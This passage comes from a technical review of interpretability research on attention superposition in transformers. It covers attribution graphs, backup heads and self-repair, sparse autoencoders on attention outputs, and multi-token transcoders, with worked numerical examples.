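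Separating credit by position also fails when two units read the same position, because they share a source. It also doesn't help with heads whose output is used only by later heads. In the induction example, the previous-token head writes at "Potter", while the model makes its prediction at the second "Harry". A head directly affects only the prediction at the position where it writes, so the previous-token head has zero direct effect on this prediction, although induction depends on it.

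### Dictionaries that see one position in one layer

Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder on the summed output of an attention layer without first choosing a head. It could learn a feature for the name "Potter" and assign it a strength of 0.98 at the second "Harry", however the output was split between the two heads. The autoencoder recovers what unit 3 writes, which neither head shows in full. Researchers have used this kind of autoencoder to survey every head in GPT-2 Small.

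The autoencoder does not recover the rest of the unit, because it receives one vector from one position, and that vector would be the same if the name had come from a different earlier position. A separate unit that links "Hogwarts" to an earlier "Potter" and carries the same name would activate the same feature, so two attention rules would appear as one. Conversely, Luger and colleagues note that dictionaries whose features each write one direction split copying by induction into many features, though it may be better understood as a single behaviour.

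A transcoder that reads only one position has an even more basic problem, because the layer's input at the second "Harry" may contain no information about "Potter".

Looking at only one layer also hides the earlier step of induction. A dictionary trained on the later layer's output would show the copied name but not what the previous-token head contributed.

### Attribution graphs leave out the same information

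Attribution graphs connect features across positions and layers. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) builds them with cross-layer transcoders, which replace MLP layers with features that can write to several later layers. To calculate how strongly one feature influences another on a given prompt, the method holds the attention patterns fixed, as in the thought experiment of Elhage and colleagues, and also fixes the normalisation scaling factors. Each link in the graph then has a well-defined strength, the sum over all routes through the heads and the residual stream.

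In the constructed example, the graph would have one link, with strength 0.49 + 0.49 = 0.98, from the "Potter" feature at the earlier position to a feature that promotes "Potter" at the second "Harry". The graph would look the same if head A carried all of it, and it would not show why either head attended to "Potter".

Ameisen and colleagues found this gap in their own results. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". Their graph links the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction, but omits the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt" that makes this induction. For a multiple-choice question about the year World War II ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the correct year. The researchers call the graphs "essentially useless"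 in such cases.

A feature that only affects where heads attend gets no link in the graph for that effect. This may explain why the word "National" had little influence in the graph when the model continued "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly through attention patterns.

Working out afterwards which heads carried a link is harder when the two features lie several layers apart. If each attention layer has 12 heads, information can pass through any one of them or stay in the residual stream and skip them all, which makes 13 options per layer. Over five layers there are

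$$13^5 = 371{,}293$$

possible routes. One of them uses no head and therefore stays at the same position. All the others involve at least one head, and a link's strength adds up whatever each of them contributes. Kamath and colleagues note that the number of routes grows exponentially with the number of layers, and they avoid the problem by using features at every layer so that each link crosses only one attention layer.

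Even within a single layer, heads may share a link. Ameisen and colleagues warn that studying the QK circuits of individual heads could mislead under attention superposition, because the interesting behaviour may be spread across heads that each have their own QK circuit.

### When later heads compensate

Removing a head may have little effect because other heads were already sharing its work, or because they took over only after the removal. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) examines a well-documented case in GPT-2 Small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads known as name movers help copy the correct name to the output. In the intact model, the logit of the correct name is 2.57 higher than that of the competing name. Removing all three name movers lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight other heads, the backup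 name movers, compensate.

In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour when they removed whole attention layers from a model with 7 billion parameters. Removing a layer should lower the predicted token's logit by at least the layer's direct effect, since later layers may also need its output. For most layers and prompts, the logit fell by less. A later attention layer often contributed more after the removal, and some MLP layers that had been lowering the logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

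Rushing and Nanda measured the same effect for single heads on ordinary text. They define self-repair as the actual change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect:

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

If removing a head with a direct effect of 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Measured this way, self-repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

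Some of it does not involve other heads at all. Before calculating the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a factor proportional to its length. Removing a head often shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and every remaining contribution grows. With $S$ and $S'$ for the factor before and after removal, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

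for a head with no other layers after it. Suppose the original logit was 15 and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21. A 2% change in scale is enough to produce nearly all the repair in the previous example. Across many layers, they estimate that this rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they advise against treating the figure as precise.

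One way to tell compensation from sharing is to check what the other heads do before anything is removed. In the constructed example, head B contributes 0.49 to unit 3 both before and after head A is removed. A pure backup contributes nothing until another head is removed. Gong and colleagues prove that measuring single heads in the intact model is not always enough to distinguish such a backup from an irrelevant head.

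Their method therefore measures how much the effect of removing a head grows after the name movers are removed. It ranks a random one of the eight known backups above a random other candidate head about 94% of the time. The best method that used only the intact model reached 67%. When the researchers first removed three other heads instead of the name movers, causing similar damage, the score fell to 40%, so the backups respond to the loss of the name movers in particular.

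Removing heads together gives further evidence about whether they compensate for each other. In the example, removing A or B alone lowers unit 3 by 0.49, and removing both lowers it by 0.98, exactly the sum. In GPT-2 Small, removing the name movers and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals. This suggests compensation but doesn't prove it, because the nonlinear layers after a shared unit could also make the combined loss larger than the sum.

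A cleaner test is to hold the other heads' outputs at their original values during the removal. This should stop any compensation but make no difference if the heads simply share a unit. When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and froze the suspected backups, the margin dropped sharply. Comparing heads within one layer also helps, because they all take the same residual stream as input. Removing one cannot change the others' outputs, so any compensation has to come from a later layer.

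The name movers pass these tests for compensation, but they are still relevant to how heads share work. Rushing and Nanda report that the backups also copy names in ordinary text, and that they start doing so on the test sentences when given the residual stream that the name movers normally read. The same unit may therefore be available in many heads and be carried by different ones depending on the context. In the toy models, by contrast, each unit is divided among the heads in fixed shares.

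Removing name movers also affects the heads that work against them. According to *Copy Suppression* (2023), two heads that normally lower the logits of names already predicted account for 39% of the repair. These heads have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. *Summing Up the Facts* suggests that name movers and such negative heads might be better understood as one unit in superposition. McGrath and colleagues also mention superposition as a possible explanation for self-repair but leave the question open.

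Induction may involve both sharing and compensation. To stop Claude 3.5 Haiku from completing "Aunt" with "Sally", Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys of roughly 3–10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of the remaining heads, they had to change fewer than half as many. Freezing may have helped because it kept later heads from compensating. The heads that still had to be changed may share the link between "Aunt" and "Sally", each carrying part of it in the intact model, but that alone would not be superposition.

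## Sparse autoencoders trained on attention outputs

If heads can share a unit, a researcher can look for features in the whole layer's output and then ask which heads contributed. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) did this in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* for all twelve layers of GPT-2 Small and one layer each of two other models. They first tried the method in an informal post, *Sparse Autoencoders Work on Attention Layer Outputs*, where they called it a promising way to investigate superposition between heads but explored that question only briefly.

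### The vector the dictionary reads

Kissane and colleagues take the heads' results at the last point where they are still separate, just before the output matrix. For head $h$, this is the weighted sum of value vectors

$$z_i^h = \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_V^h x_j$$

The researchers concatenate these vectors for all the heads in a layer. In GPT-2 Small, each layer has 12 heads of 64 dimensions, so the combined vector $z_i$ has 768 entries. The first 64 come from the first head, the next 64 from the second, and so on.

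They expected to find the same features in the layer's final output, because the output matrix is a linear map, but the heads' contributions have already merged there. Training on the long vector keeps those contributions separate. It also keeps intact any feature that several heads write together, which training a separate autoencoder on each head would break up.

The autoencoder rewrites this vector as

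$$z_i = \sum_k f_k\, d_k + b + \varepsilon$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$, scaled to length one, $f_k \ge 0$ is its strength, $b$ is a constant vector and $\varepsilon$ is whatever the dictionary fails to capture. For GPT-2 Small the training followed the recipe of Bricken and colleagues on text from the web. From time to time it also reset features that almost never activated. Each dictionary took one night on a single graphics processor.

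### Splitting a feature by head and by position

Apart from a bias term and the ReLU, a feature's strength is the dot product of $z_i$ with an encoder vector $w_k$. The encoder vector has one piece per head, just like $z_i$, so the dot product splits into a sum:

$$w_k \cdot z_i = \sum_h w_k^h \cdot z_i^h = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\big(w_k^h \cdot W_V^h x_j\big)$$

Kissane and colleagues call this direct feature attribution. Adding up the terms with the same $h$ gives each head's contribution, and adding up those with the same $j$ gives each source position's. The split is exact, but it takes the attention weights as given.

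For example, suppose a feature marks questions that begin with "Which", and a layer has three heads. At the last token of "Which option passes", head 1 gives "Which" an attention weight of 0.8, and the value vector there has a dot product of 1 with the head's piece of the encoder vector. That entry is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8. With invented numbers for the rest, the full grid is:

| | "Which" | "option" | "passes" | Head total |
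|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Head 2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Head 3 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Position total | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The feature has a strength of 2.0. Head 1 contributes 45% of this, head 2 contributes 30%, and head 3 contributes 25%. When the same strength is divided by source token, 80% comes from the token "Which".

A second measure needs no prompt. It cuts the feature's direction $d_k$ into one piece per head and compares their lengths:

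$$\text{share of head } h = \frac{\lVert d_k^h \rVert}{\sum_{h'} \lVert d_k^{h'} \rVert}$$

If the three pieces have lengths 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, the shares are 40%, 40% and 20%. These shares are the same on every prompt, unlike the contributions in the grid, which change with the text. Kissane and colleagues use the shares as a rough guide to how strongly each head writes the feature.

The "Which" feature has a real counterpart in the second layer of GELU-2L, a two-layer language model. Across 10 million tokens, three heads each explained more than 10% of the variation in its strength. Where the feature was strongly active, over 95% of the variation came from earlier "Which" tokens, so the heads together seem to carry information about that word to later positions. The feature's main direct effect is to make a question mark more likely.

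Another feature in the same layer activates on the second "black" in "blackboard: shared black" and promotes "board", which makes it a feature for one case of induction. A single head explains 94% of its variation. Kissane and colleagues checked that the feature does not activate whenever the model predicts "board". It did not activate on a sentence about fingernails "on a chalk", but it did when "chalkboard" appeared earlier in the text.

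### How much the dictionaries capture

To measure what a dictionary misses, the researchers replaced the original vector with its reconstruction and ran the language model. They compared the resulting increase in the model's loss with the increase from setting the vector to zero. If the loss is normally 3.0, and rises to 3.5 with zeros and 3.1 with the reconstruction, the dictionary has recovered 80% of the loss.

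| Model | Dictionary size | L0 | Loss recovered | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small, 12 layers | 24,576 (49,152 in layers 5 and 7) | 3–21 | 76–99% | 60–97%, average 80% |
| GELU-2L, second layer | 16,384 | 12 | 87% | 83% |
| Gemma-2B, layer 6 | 16,384 | 90 | 75% | 66% |

The recovery figures depend on how much a layer matters to the model, so they cannot be fairly compared with figures for residual stream dictionaries, where replacing activations with zeros does far more damage. Two of the paper's authors judged 30 random features per dictionary to produce the last column. For the layer at 60%, the 95% confidence interval runs from 41% to 77%. The percentages exclude dead features, which hardly ever activate, so they apply only to the working part of each dictionary.

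### A survey of every head in GPT-2 Small

Kissane and colleagues used the fixed shares to examine all 144 heads of GPT-2 Small. For each head, they picked the ten features with the largest share in that head and looked for a common theme. Heads in the first layers mostly had features for single tokens, short phrases and syntax. The features became more abstract up to about layer 9 and more grammatical again in the last layers. They found known types of head, such as induction heads and previous-token heads, and also a head that seems to copy prepositions from earlier in the text.

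In 14 of the 144 heads, all ten features were closely related. The paper concludes that at least 90% of the heads are polysemantic, which corresponds to the other 130. Of those 130, eight had a single theme with one or two exceptions, and four had exactly two themes. The remaining 118, or 82% of all heads, had a wider mixture.

Kissane and colleagues treat their figure as a lower bound, since ten features can easily miss a head's rarer roles. But the count also depends on how broadly a researcher defines a role. Head 10 in layer 5 promotes words that fit the topic of the text, and they counted it as polysemantic because the topics were unrelated. They concede that one could equally say it has a single role, tracking context.

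The researchers confirmed that one head was polysemantic without using the autoencoder. The top features of head 2 in layer 10 had suggested that it both copies digits, as in "Image 2/8 ... Image 5/8", and completes the random characters in shortened web links. The researchers built a test set for each task and removed the heads of layer 10 one at a time. On both test sets, removing head 2 raised the loss more than removing any other head in the layer.

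He and colleagues cite the survey as evidence for attention superposition, but describe it as "failed interpretation attempts for more than 90% heads". The 90% are actually heads for which the survey found more than one role, and a head with two clear roles is polysemantic but still interpretable. The survey does not give a percentage of heads that could not be interpreted.

It also could not have detected shared units, because it deliberately selected features that depend mostly on one head. Kissane and colleagues say that this misses behaviour involving several heads.

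### Two induction heads with different rules

Language models often have several induction heads that seem to do the same thing. GPT-2 Small has two in layer 5, heads 1 and 5. The researchers noticed that many of head 1's top features activate only when at least two tokens in a row match an earlier passage, as when "A B" follows an earlier "A B C" and the next token is C. They called this long-prefix induction. Head 5 usually needs only one matching token.

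They tested the difference on random repeated tokens by measuring each head's average attention to the token that induction would predict. With one matching token, head 5 scored about 0.7, but head 1 scored below 0.3. With longer matches, head 1 rose above 0.7. They then took real examples of long-prefix induction and replaced a token so that only one token still matched. Head 1's score dropped from 0.55 to 0.05, while head 5 still scored 0.43.

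The two heads follow different attention rules, as shorter repetitions show. On text with a long repetition, however, both attend to the same token, so a researcher could easily conclude that they are two halves of one unit or that one of them is redundant.

### The role of "and" in the indirect-object task

The dictionaries also helped explain how the name mover heads of GPT-2 Small find "Mary" in "John and Mary went to the store; John gave a drink to". Kevin Wang and colleagues had first mapped the heads involved in this task. They found that induction heads mark the second "John" as a repetition and also pass on a signal about position, but they did not work out what that signal contained.

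Kissane and colleagues removed the layer 5 features one at a time at the second "John". Hundreds of features activate there at least once across the test sentences, but only three lowered the model's preference for the correct name by more than 0.2 logits on average when removed. All three respond to a repeated word that earlier appeared directly before or after "and". This suggested that the signal records which side of "and" the repeated name was on.

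The researchers then ran a test without the autoencoder, replacing the outputs of attention layers 5 and 6 at the second "John" with outputs from altered sentences. In one version, they changed all the names and added filler text at the beginning and between the two mentions of the repeated name, but kept that name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93% of its preference for the correct name, measured against setting the outputs to zero. When they changed only "and" to "alongside", it kept 43%. Five other replacements for "and" left between 29% and 68%, so the drop does not depend on the choice of "alongside".

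The dictionaries could not explain the whole task. They reproduced layers 1 to 6 well enough, but the reconstructions for layers 0, 7 and 8 clearly weakened the model's preference for the correct name. Those for the last three layers strengthened this preference but distorted the model's other predictions. These last layers contain the name movers and the heads that work against them, so the method is least reliable in the layers that provide the most evidence about compensation and shared work between heads.

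### Tracing a feature back

Direct feature attribution shows which positions a feature drew on but not how the information reached them. Kissane and colleagues therefore repeat it, in a procedure they call recursive direct feature attribution:

1. Choose an active feature and split its strength by source position.
2. At an important position, use a second dictionary to write the residual stream as a sum of features, and calculate how much each contributes.
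3. Split one of those features among the token embedding and the earlier layers.
4. Write an earlier attention layer's output as features from its own dictionary, choose one, and start again.

They applied this to the text "So Dave is a really good friend isn't". A feature in layer 10 at the last token received 0.52 of its strength from "is", 0.31 from "friend" and only 0.11 from "Dave". One route back from "is" led to a feature in layer 2 that activates on the token after "Dave". Some of the information about Dave therefore seems to reach the last token through "is".

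Other parts of the computation remained unexplained. At "is", the second dictionary's error contributed 0.13, more than the 0.07 from its largest feature. The largest contribution to the residual-stream feature on this route came from an MLP layer, where the trace has to stop because MLPs are nonlinear. Because every step holds the attention patterns fixed, the procedure cannot explain why "is" mattered more than "Dave".

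### Limited help for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs based on cross-layer transcoders have the same gap, but they can pass through MLP layers. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues reported adding attention-output features to such graphs. The graphs then show the layer and position at which attention moved the information, with a feature to inspect at each step.

Jermyn and colleagues found this moderately useful, "but not as much as we expected". The new features often resembled ones already in the graph or were easy to guess from them. In the "Aunt Sally" example, a feature for the copied name would add an intermediate step, but the graph would still not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt". Attention features that span several layers simplified the graphs somewhat and gave a better tradeoff between error and L0.

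The features are still active only at the receiving position and do not explain how the attention patterns arose. Their relation to particular heads is also not fixed. In Kissane and colleagues' dictionaries, each head has a constant share in a feature's direction, but the heads need not contribute in those proportions on a given prompt.

For these reasons, Jermyn and colleagues generally prefer multi-token transcoders, which learn how a feature moves between positions together with the feature itself. Autoencoders are easier to train, however, because they need only one position at a time rather than a whole text.

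Features from an attention-output autoencoder can still help explain a later head's attention. In the indirect-object task, Kissane and colleagues isolated one path through which the layer-5 features influence a name mover's query. They expressed the name mover's keys using a dictionary for the residual stream. Eight pairs of features explained 62% of the variation in that part of the attention score over 100 prompts. This explanation came from studying the name mover's QK circuit, which the attention-output autoencoder does not model.

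### Dimensional collapse and dead features

Many features in larger dictionaries never activate. In the preprint *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026) connect this to the shape of the data. They measured how evenly the output of attention layers, taken after the output matrix, varies across its dimensions.

Their main measure is the effective rank. A singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions in the data and gives each a singular value $\sigma_k$ for how much the data vary along it. With $p_k = \sigma_k / \sum_m \sigma_m$, the effective rank is

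$$\exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k \log p_k\Big)$$

Four directions with equal singular values have an effective rank of 4. If one has a share of 0.7 and the others have 0.1 each, the effective rank is about 2.6.

In the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the attention output has 4,096 dimensions but an effective rank of about 2,523, or 62%. For MLP outputs and the residual stream, the figure is around 90%. Keeping the strongest 39.1% of the attention output's directions recovered over 99% of the model's loss, while the same recovery required 95.3% of the MLP output's directions. The attention output still varies slightly along its remaining directions, but they have little effect on the model's predictions.

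The contrast with MLP outputs also appears in the other models tested, but the contrast with the residual stream is less consistent. In the middle layer of Qwen3-4B, for example, the attention output has a higher effective rank (1,122) than the residual stream (990).

Wang and colleagues suggest that this shape causes dead features, which they define as features that never activate in 10 million tokens. An autoencoder usually starts with random directions, many of which lie mostly where the data hardly vary. Their remedy, active subspace initialisation, finds the 768 directions in which the data vary most, projects the random starting directions onto them, and initialises both the encoder and the decoder with the results. Training then proceeds as usual.

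With 32,768 features and 50 active at a time, the middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B gave these averages over three runs:

| Training method | Dead features | Reconstruction error | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | 16,144 (49%) | 0.334 | 0.0084 |
| Random start with an extra loss term against dead features | 55 | 0.322 | 0.0080 |
| Active subspace initialisation | 4 | 0.317 | 0.0078 |

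Nearly half the dictionary's features went from dead to active, but the error fell by only about 5%. In a blind rating of 50 features from each dictionary, those from the new dictionary were about as easy to interpret as those from the randomly initialized one. So the remedy makes a larger dictionary usable but does not change the kind of features it contains.

In an autoencoder with a million features, standard training left 87% of them dead. The new initialisation alone left many dead, more than the extra loss term did. The share fell below 1% only when Wang and colleagues also used SparseAdam, an optimiser that leaves inactive features unchanged. In layer 7, where the effective rank is lower, 5,308 of 32,768 features remained dead with the new initialisation alone.

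Low effective rank cannot be the only cause of dead features. In a randomly initialized dictionary with 32 active features, trained on the residual stream in the middle layer, 46% of the features were dead, although the effective rank there was 3,611. Allowing 128 active features reduced the dead share to 0.1%. Wang and colleagues call the correlation between effective rank and dead features strong but say the causal mechanism is unresolved.

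The result may apply less strongly to dictionaries like those of Kissane and colleagues, which are trained on the heads' outputs before the output matrix is applied. Wang and colleagues found that this matrix compresses the data further, which also casts some doubt on the expectation that the same features are present before and after it. If the matrix nearly erases some differences between head outputs, a dictionary trained before it may separate features that look alike afterwards.

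### Does a feature from several heads show superposition?

He and colleagues count features with contributions from several heads as evidence for attention superposition, provided each feature has a single meaning. Kissane and colleagues say only that their method may help to study attention superposition. Multiple heads contribute to the direction of the "Which" feature, but there are several possible reasons for that.

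As in the toy models, the heads might share the work even if the layer has enough of them. Redundant heads and a layer with too few heads could produce the same feature. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would have to find errors caused by sharing, like those in the five-unit model, or show that the layer cannot give each unit its own head.

The heads might also follow different attention rules, one for a nearby "Which" and another for a distant one. The autoencoder would merge these rules, just as it would merge the two rules that both carry "Potter".

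Training can combine unrelated heads into one feature. Suppose two heads write unrelated information, each with strength 1, but almost always on the same tokens. Two separate features would add 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty on feature strengths. A single feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) reproduces the same vector at a strength of 1.41, so it adds only 1.41 to the penalty. The dictionary would then contain one feature spanning both heads, although the model moves two separate pieces of information.

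Counting features also doesn't show whether there are more units than heads. In GELU-2L, Kissane and colleagues found 586 features with at least 60% of their weight in one induction head, and 450 of them passed an automatic test for induction. Each promotes a particular token, but the head may use the same attention rule to find all of these tokens, so hundreds of features could belong to a single unit.

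Wang and colleagues mention superposition as an intuitive explanation for the low effective rank. The heads in each layer of Llama-3.1-8B have just enough dimensions between them to fill all 4,096 if no two heads write to the same directions. The low rank suggests that their outputs overlap, but they would also overlap if the heads were redundant. A more direct test is to restrict each feature to a single head and measure how much worse the dictionary becomes. This requires a dictionary that learns how features move between positions.

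## Learning each feature together with the heads that carry it

An autoencoder trained on attention outputs finds what a layer writes at a position, but not the rule that brought it there. In April 2025, Jermyn and colleagues described the multi-token transcoder (MTC), a dictionary that learns both together. Each of its features has its own learned mixture of the model's attention heads. Comparing the MTC with a version that restricts every feature to one head shows how much the mixtures matter. Their results are preliminary and come from an 18-layer transformer.

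### From source to destination

An MTC stands in for one layer of the model. It receives the residual stream at every position of a text, just before the layer, and the attention patterns that the layer's heads produced on that text. At each position $j$, an encoder calculates how strongly feature $k$ is present, as in a sparse autoencoder:

$$f_{k,j} = \mathrm{ReLU}(w_k \cdot x_j + b_k)$$

Each feature also has a head loading vector, which contains one number $\ell_{kh}$ for every head $h$. These numbers mix the heads' attention patterns into a pattern for that feature alone:

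$$P^k_{ij} = \sum_h \ell_{kh}\, A^h_{ij}$$

The MTC moves the feature's strength along this pattern, and a decoder writes the feature's output direction $d_k$ at the receiving position. Apart from a constant, the prediction for position $i$ is

$$\hat{y}_i = \sum_k g_{k,i}\, d_k, \qquad g_{k,i} = \sum_{j \le i} P^k_{ij}\, f_{k,j}$$

A feature has both parts of an attention unit. The mixture $P^k$ determines which positions it links, and $w_k$ and $d_k$ determine what it reads and writes. It reads one direction and writes one direction, so its OV circuit is one-dimensional.

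For example, take the four tokens "Harry Potter saw Harry" and a layer with two heads, A and B. Suppose a feature for the name "Potter" has strength 2 at "Potter" and zero elsewhere, and loadings of 0.8 on head A and 0.5 on head B. With invented attention weights, the later positions receive:

| Receiving token | Head A's weight on "Potter" | Head B's weight on "Potter" | Mixed weight | Strength received |
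|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Potter" | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| "saw" | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| second "Harry" | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.76 | 1.52 |

At the second "Harry", the mixed weight is 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.76, and the decoder writes $1.52\, d_k$. Head A contributes 74% of this and head B the rest. The first "Harry" receives nothing, because it cannot attend to a later token.

Training minimises the squared error of the prediction plus a penalty on the source strengths. A second, usually far smaller penalty applies when the encoder's value before the ReLU is negative. It prevents dead features by pulling inactive ones towards the point where they would activate. To save computation, the MTC moves only the features with the largest total strength over the whole text. This lets later tokens affect earlier predictions, but Jermyn and colleagues allowed enough features that the cut-off mattered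 only early in training.

The training target can be either the attention layer's output or the residual stream after the following MLP. The second option adds an identity pattern, an artificial head that always attends from a token to itself. This lets a feature behave like an MLP feature, or both move information and process it. Many features trained on the second target used only the current token. Far fewer did when the target was the attention output alone, but some still did, so attention heads also seem to do some purely local computation.

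### What the features do

Jermyn and colleagues trained MTCs with 100,000 features and found many with clear attention patterns. One attends to surprising inputs, such as an occasional 2 in a list of 1s or the first place where repetitive code breaks its pattern. Others perform induction and mostly load on known induction heads. Often, several induction features have nearly identical loadings.

Negative loadings allow behaviour that no single head could produce. One common type of feature attends positively to the current token and negatively to the previous one. If one head attends only to the current token and another only to the previous one, loadings of 1 and −1 give a received strength of $f_{k,i} - f_{k,i-1}$, which is nonzero only where the property changes from one token to the next. Jermyn and colleagues suggest an analogy with edge detectors in vision but do not know what the model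 uses these features for. Another feature tracks sentiment in passages where a negative statement is about to be reversed. It writes with a positive sign up to the reversal and a negative sign after it.

### Binding each feature to one head

To test for attention superposition, Jermyn and colleagues trained a second kind of MTC that keeps only one entry of each head loading vector. At equal reconstruction error, these single-head dictionaries usually had two to four times as many active features (L0) as ordinary MTCs. Their features also looked worse on inspection, and much more often linked tokens that seemed unrelated or did not fit the feature's usual pattern.

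The "Potter" example shows where the extra features can come from. A feature bound to head A could still deliver 1.52 at the second "Harry" if its loading rose to 1.09, but it would then deliver 0.22 at "saw" instead of 0.36. Correcting this requires a second dictionary feature with the same input and output directions, bound to head B. Both features are active at "Potter", so L0 counts one unit as two features.

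Jermyn and colleagues called the result a "moderate update" towards attention superposition. It is the most direct quantitative evidence so far that attention is easier to describe when features can use several heads. However, the ordinary MTC was guaranteed some advantage because it can also represent every single-head pattern and has more trainable parameters, so only the size of the gap is informative. A factor of two to four is large, but it has several possible causes.

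Exact composition could contribute to the gap between MTCs that mix heads and single-head MTCs. In the model with two units and two heads, an MTC could recover both units by mixing the heads, but a single-head MTC could recover neither, although the layer has as many heads as units. The comparison therefore measures how widely the model distributes its units across heads, whether or not heads are scarce. The difference features might also contribute to the gap, since each needs two heads. And if the single entry could be the identity pattern, a feature that combined local processing with one real head would lose one of them, but that loss would not be evidence of sharing between heads.

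Another question is whether an MTC could separate units that really are in superposition, since linear mixing alone cannot. Take the five-unit toy model again, and write $U_i$ for the true pattern of unit $i$. If feature 1 has loadings equal to unit 1's shares in the two heads, its pattern is

$$U_1 + 0.31\,U_2 - 0.81\,U_3 - 0.81\,U_4 + 0.31\,U_5$$

The last four terms are interference, but they only matter where feature 1 is active at the source. If the information unit 1 carries is missing from the positions the other units link, the encoder outputs zero there and nothing moves along the wrong links. The encoder can therefore do the filtering that the ReLU did in the toy model, but not when two units read the same property at the same position and differ only in where they send it.

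The same filtering would help with a polysemantic head. A feature loaded on the line-width head but active only at the token "1" could capture that head's behaviour on years but not on newlines. Luger and colleagues suggest testing MTCs and similar methods on a few early-layer heads whose behaviour is already understood.

MTCs mix attention patterns in the same way as the five-unit model, which Jermyn and colleagues also counted as evidence for superposition. This evidence is weaker if that model is unrealistic. Luger and colleagues, who include some of the same researchers, wrote a year later that it isn't clear whether such toy models capture anything that occurs in real heads.

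None of the reported comparisons changes a feature inside the original model. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) grades claims about features by their evidence and reserves the strongest grade for results that include an intervention. Here, a researcher could remove one feature's contribution from all the heads it loads on and check whether the corresponding behaviour disappears while the heads' other behaviours remain.

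Some researchers bind features to single heads on purpose. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) studies CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Its transcoder has a separate encoder for each head's output and one decoder that predicts the combined output of the attention block. Separate encoders keep unrelated heads from merging into one feature. But a unit spread over two heads has to appear as two features, so the design can't represent the kind of sharing that an MTC is designed to find.

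### Do the rule and the content belong together?

An MTC gains little from learning features together with the heads that move them unless where information moves depends on what moves. If the two were independent, a researcher could first find features with an ordinary autoencoder and then work out which heads move them. Jermyn and colleagues tested for this dependence in two ways.

Jermyn and colleagues first passed each autoencoder feature through whichever head moved it most in a given text, then compared the results by eye with MTC features on the same texts. Each method had an advantage in this comparison. An MTC feature could use several heads, but only in a fixed mixture, while an autoencoder feature used one head that could change from text to text. The MTC features looked somewhat cleaner, "but not hugely so", and they treated this as weak evidence for coupling. They had not tried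 moving the autoencoder features through all the heads at once.

In the second test, which was quantitative, they trained an encoder only to reconstruct activations at a single position, and trained a single-head MTC decoder to move the resulting features. The two kinds of training step alternated on the same texts, but errors in moving the features could not change the encoder. They compared this model with an ordinary single-head MTC, so neither had the advantage of mixed heads. The model with the reconstruction-trained encoder did somewhat better when L0 was very low and the error high, but elsewhere it was about equal or substantially worse. Its features were also much harder to interpret, and often attended broadly or had several meanings.

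Jermyn and colleagues concluded that the QK and OV conditions are "likely coupled". However, the second test also penalises the autoencoder for representing information that this attention layer never moves, which the autoencoder must do to reconstruct the residual stream. Its features could therefore fit attention poorly even if every piece of information that does move could follow any rule. A fairer baseline would use features chosen for the information that leaves each position, without letting the encoder learn where that information goes.

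### Narrow and broad units

A skip-trigram needs to carry only one fact, but induction has to copy many different tokens, so attention units might fall into two families, narrow ones with one OV dimension and broad ones with many. An MTC cannot represent a broad unit as one feature, but it can use a group of features that share an attention pattern and carry different information. These features would have similar head loadings.

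Jermyn and colleagues looked for these groups with $k$-means clustering, which divides vectors into $k$ groups around $k$ averages. Several groups made sense, including one that performs induction, one that performs induction in code, one that tracks where the current token is in a sentence or clause, and one that probably helps predict delimiters. If there were two families, the clustering should have produced many small groups for skip-trigrams and related rules, and a few large ones for copying.

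The group sizes followed a smooth power law, in which small groups were common and larger ones became steadily rarer, with no gap between them. This held when the researchers varied $k$ over many orders of magnitude. They suggest that induction may come in broad and narrow forms, and that some relatives of skip-trigrams may carry a few dimensions at a time.

The number of features in a group is only a rough guide to the number of dimensions. A head with 64-dimensional values can write in at most 64 independent directions, but a dictionary can describe its output with hundreds of overlapping features. Group size also depends on how finely the dictionary splits common behaviours. For example, copying ten surnames could appear as ten features or as one. The smooth distribution is still evidence against two sharply separated families, unless this splitting blurred the gap between them.

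Luger and colleagues also allow for a wide range. They think most units might need only two to six dimensions, but some might need nearly as many as a whole head. One possible case is a head in Claude 3.5 Haiku that copies whatever earlier content is about to come up in the model's output, including the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Their best guess is that this is a single behaviour, although they have not surveyed the head systematically. Jermyn and colleagues proposed giving MTC features different numbers of dimensions, which would let one feature capture the whole of such a behaviour.

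### Units that span layers

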